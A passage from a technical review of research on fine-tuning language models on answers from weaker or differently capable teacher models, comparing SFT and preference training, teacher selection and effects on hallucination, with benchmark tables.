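In another WebShop comparison, Llama-3-8B remained the student while the teacher varied. The student scored 60.8 after expert training. After training on the best paths, it scored 63.7 with Llama-2-7B as the teacher and 65.3 with Llama-2-13B, which had itself scored 51.0. A better teacher helped, even though both teachers were well below the student's level.

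It is unclear whether these students were untuned at the start. In the description of the search method, the strong model learns directly from the selected paths, but other passages describe training on weak trajectories as an update to a model already trained on expert ones. The study compares the students with the teacher and with two kinds of expert training, but it has no prompted baseline.

### Reasoning traces from weaker reasoners

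Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, make all three comparisons with students that were clearly base models. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on long maths solutions written by smaller models from the same family, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The ceiling is the student's score after its own reinforcement learning. These are the results on MATH-500 for the 7-billion-parameter student, a version specialised in maths:

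| Model | 0.5B teacher | 1.5B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Student trained on all of the teacher's solutions | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Student trained only on solutions with correct answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| Ceiling | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The student trained on unfiltered solutions from the smaller teacher scored well above that teacher but 8 points below its own score before training. The study's measure of success, which works like PGR, still gives this run 41%. The result is −41% when measured from the untrained student's score. The student also got worse on two of the other three maths tests.

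The larger teacher did much better, and its errors did little harm. Training only on its solutions with wrong answers still raised the student to 70.2%. Training on LIMO, a collection of high-quality reasoning demonstrations, gave 70.4%, although LIMO uses different problems. Yuan and colleagues conclude that how a teacher reasons matters more than its size or accuracy.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. The untrained student scored 14.1% on GPQA, where guessing among four options should give about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. A better prompt might have closed part of that gap.

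### The missing matched experiment

A direct test would train copies of the same base model on answers to the same requests from a range of teachers, then compare the resulting students. At least one teacher would need to be clearly weaker than the student and one clearly stronger. No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report such a test for general instructions, but several report similar ones.

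Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, had three tuned models answer the same 250,333 real user requests, and trained three base models on each set of answers. GPT-4o then graded the students on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. These are the scores after training on the teachers' ordinary answers:

| Teacher | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Gemma-3-4B base |
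|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.95 | 60.23 | 30.42 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42.32 | 57.32 | 30.70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.30 | 60.53 | 34.29 |

Changing the teacher changed scores by 3 to 6 points, while changing the student changed them by 26 to 30. This would be expected if a student's performance depends mostly on its own pretraining. However, all three teachers were capable assistants and none was smaller than its student, so the table has no results for poor teachers.

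*Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes many more teachers, 19, on a shared set of requests. But its main experiments use students of only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and mostly test ways of choosing or mixing teachers.

Other studies include weaker teachers but are limited to maths or code. Yuan and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reasoning teachers of different sizes. Replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 7-billion one improved the student's maths score by 11.4%, and moving to a 32-billion one added only 0.4%.

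In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li and colleagues found a larger benefit from strong teachers. Their 7- and 32-billion-parameter students gained on average over 5 points more from a large teacher than from a small one, but they were already tuned. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a tuned 30-billion-parameter model did 2.8% worse on programming problems after training on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers than after training on its own answers.

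*Trust Functions* (2026) reports results on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations. The teacher, a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, scored 38.5%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 51.7% before training, 61.2% after training on the teacher's answers and 62.5% after training on correct ones. The study measures gains from the untrained student's score, so training on the teacher's answers recovered 88% of the gain from training on correct ones.

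This is a clear gain, though the results don't establish that the students were base models. The teacher also improved, to 46.5%, when trained on its own answers, so part of the benefit may come from learning how to respond to the test. The answers are also single choices, so the experiment is closer to the work of Burns and colleagues than to instruction tuning.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tests teachers ranging from much smaller to much larger than the student, but during pretraining. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student learned partly from ordinary text and partly from a teacher's predictions. An 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's predictions by up to about 9%. A 0.5-billion-parameter teacher made them worse whenever its weight in training exceeded 0.2, and by up to 18% at full weight. The harm could be much smaller in a short SFT run.

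## Tuned models that got worse after training on weaker answers

Most base models trained on a weaker model's answers ended up better than their teachers. Tuned models have done much worse. In several experiments they fell well below their original scores, and a few fell below their teachers.

### Old chatbots' answers for Llama 3

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, began with UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests and answers from many chatbots, with each answer scored by GPT-4. They removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, which rates chatbots from users' votes. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and left 14 older models, including Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The highest rated of these was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. The students were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rated 1103, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1176. The teachers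 were weaker than the students by rating, though some were much larger.

The researchers trained each student by SFT on the better-scoring answer to each request. They also tried preference training, which uses that answer together with a worse one. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter student:

| Test | Before | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
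| MATH (competition maths) | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preferred answers) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Average | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

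SFT lowered every score, but very unevenly. AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval account for 55% of the total drop, while reasoning and programming scores hardly changed. The two tests with the largest drops mostly measure how well a model responds to a request, which is largely what instruction tuning teaches.

After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model's average was below what the 3-billion-parameter model had scored before SFT (57.8). The smaller student lost only half as much, falling to 54.0. That makes sense if training on the answers moves each student towards the teachers' level, since the smaller one started closer to it. But imitation of the teachers can't by itself explain why the larger student also ended up lower than the smaller one on AlpacaEval 2 (8.9 vs. 12.3) and IFEval (59.9 vs. 68.0), since both trained on the same answers.

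### How much of the loss comes from retraining

Some of the damage might come from putting an already tuned model through more SFT, regardless of who wrote the answers. To check this, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 requests and then trained it on its own answers. Its average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7. Programming fell the most, by 3.6 points, and MMLU rose slightly. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to these answers at the expense of its broader abilities.

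The control's loss of 1.2 points is about 15% of the 7.8 points that the same model lost after training on weak answers. The true share could be larger, because the control used different requests and the researchers searched a lower range of learning rates for it, and lower rates should do less damage.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that the answers themselves matter. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that the Allen Institute for AI had tuned with SFT alone, and the teachers were Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. SFT improved the student only when the teacher was stronger, and the improvement grew with the teacher's strength. If retraining itself caused most of the harm, the choice of teacher would have mattered less.

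Weak demonstrations can also damage a tuned model's formatting. When Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to include bold section headings in its answers, it wrote 5.9 of them on average. They then had it write answers with an exact number of headings and trained it on those. Training on answers with three headings reduced its average to 4.4, and training on answers with two reduced it to 2.9. The model had written these answers itself, so they probably contained few errors it would not have made anyway, and the training only replaced its usual layout with a sparser one. Training on answers with nine headings raised the average to 24.6, far beyond anything in the data, so the size of these changes is hard to interpret.

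### The same answers in pairs

Preference training on the weak answers did no such harm. Geng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r to the same request. Write p₀ for the model before training, σ for a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β for a constant that sets the strength of the preference. In its basic form, the loss for one pair is

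L = −log σ( β [ log p_θ(y_c | x)/p₀(y_c | x) − log p_θ(y_r | x)/p₀(y_r | x) ] )

SFT trains the model to make the chosen answer more probable, while DPO trains it to make that answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Habits and mistakes that appear in both answers therefore have much less effect in DPO.

The headings experiment shows the difference. When the chosen answers had three headings and the rejected ones two, the model's average number of headings rose from 5.9 to 81.1, and it put almost every word in bold. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers cut the average to 1.1, and using three headings in both barely changed it (6.1). The model had learned to add more headings rather than to write three. This hardly made it a better assistant, but it did go beyond both answers in the direction that separated them.

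Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Suppose the right answer depends on an unknown direction in a high-dimensional space, and two teachers have imperfect estimates of it, θ_c and θ_r. Training a student to prefer the first teacher's labels over the second's moves it, on average, along θ_c − θ_r (with both scaled to length 1). This difference points partly towards the true direction whenever θ_c is more accurate than θ_r, even if both teachers are worse than the student. For example, if a student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve it once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training has to stop in time, because the student also picks up the teachers' errors as it continues.

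The gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was small, at 0.6 points, and it relied on GPT-4's scores to decide which answer was better. A larger experiment did without a strong judge. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which the chosen answer simply came from the larger of two small models:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen model's own average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 57.2 |
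| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The developer's own preference data | – | 63.0 |

The developer's data used much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The pairs that did slightly better had chosen answers from a model about as good as the student, so the two rows above that result are stronger evidence about weak teachers. Preference training does not always help, since the student got worse when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the chosen answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one supplied the rejected answers.

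The weak answers therefore contained something useful to a stronger model, which SFT failed to extract.

### Learning to talk like a pirate

Somerstep and colleagues designed an experiment to measure format and content separately. They told four small chat models, with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, to answer questions like pirates, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on those answers. They never told the fine-tuned models to talk like pirates. GPT-4o then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions from 1 to 10, once for content and once for voice. The new questions included 100 based on AlpacaEval 2 and 100 based on TruthfulQA.

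The students learned the teacher's voice, but their content scores fell substantially below those of the original models. On the TruthfulQA questions, the drop was larger when the teacher's own content was worse. The paper's theory, which treats the student as a blend of the teacher and the original model, predicts this.

An answer can fail without containing a false statement. In one example, the prompt asked for words that rhyme with "instruct". The original GPT-3.5-Turbo listed "conduct", "construct" and others. The version trained on Falcon-7B's answers greeted the user as a pirate, announced that it would be giving instruction in rhyming, winked, and offered no rhymes. It had presumably not forgotten the rhymes, but it had learned to put on a performance instead of answering.

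Somerstep and colleagues also tried training in two steps, with the small model teaching GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo teaching GPT-4o-mini. They report that this gives some protection against the loss of accuracy. In another variant, GPT-4o-mini trained on two answers to each question, one from the small model and one of its own. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on the TruthfulQA questions:

| Small teacher | Content, two steps | Voice, two steps | Content, own answers added | Voice, own answers added |
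|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.29 | 8.47 | 6.45 | 5.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.79 | 8.42 | 7.92 | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.12 | 7.87 | 7.18 | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 2.88 | 4.49 | 6.14 | 3.57 |

Adding the student's own answers preserved more of the content but also much of the original voice. Neither method preserved the content while changing the voice. The student trained on Falcon's answers did badly on both content and voice, so even a simple format doesn't transfer reliably from every teacher.

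A judge may mark down a pirate's answer for being vague or silly, even if nothing in it is wrong. The maths experiments avoid this problem because GPT-4o compared each solution with an answer key. Three of the small models trained on correct solutions, then wrote solutions for the students. None of these three teachers' solutions improved GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K or MATH, and training on them often made it substantially worse.

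Somerstep and colleagues also measured the effect of deliberate factual errors. GPT-4o wrote short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs, then put mistakes into them. One corrupted biography described the astronomer Vera Rubin as a botanist with a Nobel Prize in Literature. After training on the 52 corrupted biographies, the students always chose a woman when asked for a story about someone in one of these jobs. Before training, GPT-3.5-Turbo had done so 71% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%. When the researchers asked about the 52 women by name, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy score fell from 8.97 to 7.80 out of 10, and GPT-4o-mini's from 8.76 to 6.81. The students had fully learned to choose women, the pattern shared by all the examples, but had only partly learned the individual errors.

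### Teachers before and after preference training

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports similar losses. It compares a new method with plain SFT on a weak model's answers and lists the plain version twice, as "pre" and "post". The "pre" answers come from an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, as its developer released it. The "post" answers come from the same model after the researchers gave it further preference training.

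The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The scores below average four win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult requests:

| Model | Qwen2.5, 3B teaching 7B | Llama 3, 3B teaching 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher as released ("pre") | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Teacher after preference training ("post") | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Student before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student after SFT on "pre" answers | 23.4 | 14.1 |
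| Student after SFT on "post" answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |

(The published table gives 29.6 for the preference-trained Llama teacher, but its four scores average 31.3. The first row also differs slightly from the published averages.)

Only the "pre" answers come from a weaker teacher. The preference-trained teachers did better than their students on these tests, so the small gains in the last row don't show that weak demonstrations help. The small size of the gains is more notable, since both students remained below their teachers.

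With "pre" answers, the Qwen student fell almost exactly to its teacher's level, as expected from the loss if a student copies its teacher perfectly. The Llama student ended more than 7 points below its teacher, and it did just as badly with a Qwen teacher, scoring 14.4. The pattern held when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge. Imitation alone would not put a student below its teacher, so the training must also have disrupted something that the teacher's answers did not replace.

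Tests with fixed answers showed smaller losses. After SFT on weak answers, the Qwen student's MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 67.6% and its GSM8K score from 80.4% to 75.3%. The Llama student's scores fell by 4.7 and 4.2 points, respectively. The paper doesn't specify whether these runs used "pre" or "post" answers. Retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the losses. The same small models produced better answers with a different way of choosing tokens, and SFT on those answers didn't lower the score on any of the seven tests by more than 1.3 points.

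### What a base model has to lose

All of these students could already follow instructions before training on weak demonstrations. Geng and colleagues point out that earlier weak-to-strong research had concentrated on base models. Somerstep and colleagues call their students, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, "unaligned", but only in the sense that the models had not been trained to talk like pirates. A weaker teacher can add little useful format to a tuned model and can damage it in many ways. None of the three papers trained the untuned version of its student on the same answers, so the effect on a base model has to be inferred from the ways the tuned models got worse.

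Much of the harm seems to come from losing earlier tuning, which should not affect a base model because it has had none. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost the most on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, and its final average of 56.1 is close to the 56.6 that Tülu-3-8B-SFT scores on the same eight tests. Tülu-3-8B-SFT comes from the same base model and has had SFT on good demonstrations but no preference training. Training on the weak answers may therefore have undone most of the benefit of Meta's later tuning, leaving a model much like one that had only had SFT. The similar averages could be a coincidence, because Tülu is much better on IFEval (71.3 vs. 59.9) and slightly worse on maths.

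Training on weaker answers should damage a base model's grasp of facts and methods as it does a tuned model's. Both models learned these in the same pretraining, and the SFT loss rewards both equally for copying a false biography or a bad solution. Somerstep and colleagues' results on biographies and maths are therefore more relevant to base models than the fall in AlpacaEval 2 scores.

Bad habits should carry over too, and a base model might pick them up more readily than a tuned one. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a strong tendency to answer questions, but it still learned to play a pirate instead of answering. A base model's tendency to answer is weaker, so the responses of a teacher that dodges questions would be its main example of how an assistant behaves.

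A short training run might damage the content of a base model's answers less than a tuned model's, because much of the base model's early loss comes from the unfamiliar format. A tuned model already uses the format, so more of its loss comes from other differences from the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes. Nobody has measured this directly for the students discussed here.

### The prompted base model as a baseline

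The contrast between base and tuned students also depends on how the base model is scored before training. Suppose the bad content in weak demonstrations takes 6 points off any student's final score. A tuned model that starts at 62 ends at 56. A base model with a bare prompt starts at 20, because it rambles or fails to answer, and also ends at 56 after the same training. The bad content does the same damage to both models, but the tuned model appears to lose 6 points while the base model appears to gain 36.

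If a good prompt raises the untrained base model to 58, training on the weaker model's answers has made the base model worse too. Such a prompt is realistic, since URIAL beat the developers' own tuning with two base models. A base model with that prompt already has most of the format, so, like a tuned model, it has little to gain from a weak teacher. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. For a base model, a fair version of that test gives the untrained model a good prompt.

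Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model got worse at maths after training on all of the smallest teacher's solutions, even though no special prompt had raised its starting score and made it harder to beat. The model improved when it trained on solutions from a somewhat better teacher. So a very poor teacher can harm even an untuned student, though a moderately weak one can still help.

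A developer may prefer the trained model even if the prompt does slightly better, because URIAL adds about 1,000 tokens to every request. But this overhead doesn't mean the weak teacher's answers did no harm. A few good examples are also much easier to write than thousands, particularly if they cover easy questions. The gap between the two kinds of student is probably narrowing, since many recent base models have already seen instruction data during pretraining.

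## Which teachers write useful demonstrations

The choice of teacher matters because a very poor teacher can harm even a base model. Several studies have found that a model's benchmark scores poorly predict how well its answers train another model.

### Twenty teachers and five base models

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared 20 teachers: GPT-4 and 19 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each open model answered the same 100,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. The researchers then trained five base models on each set of answers.

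A GPT judge compared the students' answers with those of GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The scores below average the two win rates, using the version of AlpacaEval 2's that corrects for answer length. They are low because the opponents were much stronger than the students. The columns are the students, and Minitron-4B is a cut-down Llama 3.1:

| Teacher | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Minitron-4B |
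|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 4.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Gemma-2-9b was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b for four of the five students, and Llama-3.1-405B was no better than the 70B version. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. When the researchers trained Minitron-4B on four different samples of 80,000 requests, its score varied by about a point, so the two Llama teachers effectively tied, which is still surprising because one is almost six times larger than the other.

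The teacher's family mattered more than its size. Minitron-4B scored 15.0 with Qwen2.5-72B as its teacher and 7.1 with Llama-3.1-70B. The quality of individual answers mattered less. When Gemma-2-9b wrote five answers to each request, training Minitron-4B on the best instead of the worst raised its score only from 12.0 to 13.9.

Two students, Gemma-2-2B (12.9) and Qwen2.5-3B (19.8), did best with answers from the tuned version of the same model. A developer tuning a new base model has no such teacher, but the result suggests that students learn well from text similar to what they would generate themselves.

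GPT-4 came last in a separate comparison of seven teachers, which used Minitron-4B as the student and a different set of 100,000 requests. The student scored 5.72 after training on GPT-4's answers, 12.05 with Qwen2.5-7B's and 16.15 with Qwen2.5-72B's.

### Teachers smaller than their students

Most of these teachers were larger than their students, with a few exceptions. Qwen2-1.5B was the worst of the 19 open teachers for all four students larger than itself. Gemma-2-2b was much better. It beat Llama-3.1-405B by about 3 points with Llama-3.2-3B and Minitron-4B as students, and tied with it when the student was Qwen2.5-3B.

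Xu and colleagues also trained a larger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on answers from 11 of the teachers:

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 17.1 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.5 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.7 | 25.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 25.7 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.5 | 28.6 | 23.1 |
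| Gemma-2-27b | 25.1 | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.2 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.7 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.4 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

(The averages here follow the paper's definition. The published ones for this student also include AlpacaEval 2's uncorrected win rate, which gives 17.45 for Gemma-2-2b, 21.61 for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.30 for Llama-3.1-405B.)

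The first three teachers are smaller than the student. Gemma-2-2b, with a quarter of the student's parameters, was about as useful as Llama-3.1-405B, and Qwen2.5-7B did roughly as well as the 14B and 32B versions. Still, the best teacher was large, and replacing Gemma-2-2b with Gemma-2-9b added 8 points. Size predicts a teacher's usefulness better within a model family than across families, but not reliably.

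These results are the closest thing to a matched test of small teachers on general instructions, but they don't include the teachers' own scores or a prompted baseline. It is therefore unclear whether any student outperformed its teacher, or how much more training on the small teachers' answers helped than a good prompt alone would have.

### A reward adjusted for compatibility

Xu and colleagues explain the paradox by compatibility. They compare a large teacher's answers to a college textbook, which may be excellent but too hard for a child in primary school. To predict which teacher will suit a student, they score each set of answers D with a compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR):

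CAR(D, θ) = r(D) / (1 + β · L(D, θ))

Here r(D) is the average quality of the answers according to a reward model, and L(D, θ) is their average loss under the student before instruction tuning. The constant β, which they set to 3, controls how much a high loss counts against a teacher. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 12 and a loss of 0.8, and another's have 10 and 0.5. The first teacher's CAR is 12/3.4, or about 3.5, and the second's is 10/2.5, or 4.0, so the second ranks higher despite its lower reward.

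The researchers ranked the teachers by CAR and compared this with the ranking of the trained students, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. The correlation averaged 0.89 over the five students, compared with 0.87 for the reward alone. CAR's adjustment to the reward helped most with Qwen2.5-3B (0.81 vs. 0.75) and made almost no difference with Llama-3.2-3B. With a weaker reward model, it lowered the correlation for Qwen2-1.5B.

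So most of CAR's success comes from the quality of the answers, and the evidence that compatibility explains the paradox is weak. A teacher can also score well on benchmarks without answering ordinary requests well. A small model that explains things clearly can write better demonstrations than a large one that answers in a line or two.

### Length and style in the judges' scores

These results may simply reflect that judges prefer long, well-formatted answers and some teachers write more of them. Xu and colleagues suspect this explains GPT-4's result, since its answers were shorter than the open models'. Human raters similarly overrated imitation models, whose confident style hid their errors.

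Length can explain only part of the pattern. Ranking teachers by the average length of their answers gave a correlation of 0.59 with the students' results, well below the reward model's 0.87. On AlpacaEval 2, correcting for length raised the win rate of GPT-4's student only from 5.70 to 6.63, still the lowest of the seven. Small differences between teachers are less reliable, since the correction can reverse them. With Llama-3.1-8B as the student, Gemma-2-27b was the better teacher on the uncorrected win rate (24.6 vs. 22.9), but Gemma-2-9b was slightly better after the correction.

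The correction doesn't adjust for lists, headings or tone. The reward model may also have the same preferences as the judge, which would inflate its correlation with the results. A better test uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, did this for maths and code. They trained the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples at a time from six tuned models. Their measure is also called performance gap recovered, but it starts from a more useful place than that of Burns and colleagues. Zero is the base model's score with a few worked examples in its prompt, and 100% is the score of Meta's own tuned version. These are the results when every teacher answered the same requests:

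| Teacher | Teacher's own average score | Maths | Code | Instruction following | Average recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 46.7% | 28.5% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 29.0% | 44.5% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.4 | 48.1% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.0 | 31.7% | 35.4% | 4.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.6 | 23.0% | 37.1% | 4.5% | 21.5% |
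| Llama-3.1-8B (tuned) | 50.2 | 27.6% | 25.8% | 5.0% | 19.4% |

The ranking of teachers within a subject is often surprising. GPT-4o-mini was the best maths teacher but the worst code teacher, and Llama-3.1-8B was a better maths teacher than the 70B version. A judge's preferences can't explain these results, because no judge scores the maths and code tests.

Kim, Suk and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to solve problems doesn't strongly predict its value as a teacher. Across all their settings, the relationship was either very weak (R² below 0.1, explaining less than a tenth of the variation) or not statistically significant. But in two of those settings the teacher also wrote or revised the requests. When teachers wrote new coding problems with solutions, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B recovered 55.7% of the gap, against 12.6% for the 405B version. In the table above, where the teachers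 wrote only the answers, the averages rise with the teachers' own scores without exception. With six teachers this could be luck, but it suggests that general ability helps modestly in writing demonstrations. A teacher that scored 31 points higher recovered only 16 points more of the gap.

Every figure in the table is positive, so training on these demonstrations beat prompting with a few examples in every case. This is encouraging for teachers the same size as the student, but none of the six teachers was smaller than the student.

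The researchers also tried to predict a teacher's value from the data it wrote. They combined measures of answer quality, the difficulty and variety of the requests, and how predictable the answers were to the base model. With the teacher's own ability included, these measures explained only about a third of the variation in teachers' value (R² = 0.325).

### What a strong teacher can damage

A more recent case shows how uneven a teacher's effect can be. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a tuned model, to answer questions about long documents. Three larger models answered the same questions, and the researchers trained a copy of the student on each set of about 9,600 answers. These are scores on CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply rules and facts from a document, with the median length of the reasoning in tokens:

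| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning | Student's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 | – | 3,026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |

The student trained on answers from Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, was no better than the student of the weakest teacher. Each student copied the length of its teacher's reasoning, and Kimi-K3 solves these tasks with fairly little reasoning. In one example, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who brushes off personal questions. Kimi-K3 did this correctly, but its student reasoned briefly, missed the personal part of the question and broke the rule. The student trained on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers checked the rules at greater length and got it right. Brief reasoning that works for a strong model may therefore work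 poorly for a student that copies it.

GLM-5.2's answers helped on CL-bench but made the student worse at following instructions in general:

| Test of instruction following | Before | After GLM-5.2's answers | After Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 57.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 |
| IFEval | 94.2 | 88.8 | 95.1 |
| InverseIFEval | 70.8 | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| MultiChallenge | 59.4 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
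| AdvancedIF | 59.6 | 50.6 | 62.9 |

The questions were the same in both runs, so neither retraining nor the subject matter can account for the difference. GLM-5.2 was well ahead of the student on CL-bench, and Wu and colleagues don't report its scores on these five tests, so the results don't show that a weaker teacher caused the drop. A developer who tested only the target task would have missed it. The same training also raised the student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 85.7 to 90.3. Wu and colleagues suspect that the student's general abilities depend heavily on the teacher, but leave the cause to later work.

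### When the teacher and student know different things

Even a good teacher can write harmful demonstrations if it knows things the model doesn't. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made this argument in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, and The Decoder's report on the talk gives two film questions as examples. If a model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it to say so teaches it to answer correctly from its own knowledge. But a model that has never come across the Han Solo film learns to guess when it is trained to give the title, even though the title is correct.

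Training on wrong answers can teach a model to withhold what it knows. Schulman expected models like Alpaca, which learn from a larger model's answers, to have the opposite problem and state things they don't know.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument about human demonstrators. An expert who knows something doesn't need to ask or look it up. A model that imitates the expert will ask just as rarely, so it has to fill in the missing fact. If h is the fact that only the expert knows, the imitator's probability of an action x is

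P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. This is the same as drawing a value of h at random from the model's own beliefs and then acting as if it were certain. When the model knows more than the demonstrator, it discards what it knows in order to act as the demonstrator would. Gao considers this less dangerous than confident guessing, but notes that it can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Both can happen in one model if the demonstrator knows more about some subjects and less about others.

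Suppose a student model can answer 80 of 100 questions. A teacher that can answer all 100 always replies, so a student that copies this habit will guess on 20. If the teacher can answer only 50, all of which the student can also answer, and replies that it can't answer the rest, a student that imitates it perfectly would decline 50 questions, including 30 it could have answered.

Most weak chatbots guess when they can't answer a question correctly. A teacher that guesses would train the student to give plausible wrong answers to those 30 questions.

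### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first half of Schulman's argument. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with 10 different prompts, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

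- Highly known: the most probable answer was always right.
- Maybe known: it was right with some prompts.
- Weakly known: it was never right, but some of the random samples were.
- Unknown: the model never gave the right answer.

They trained copies of the model on equal numbers of facts from each group and tested them on other questions. The table compares the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised everything:

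| Training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

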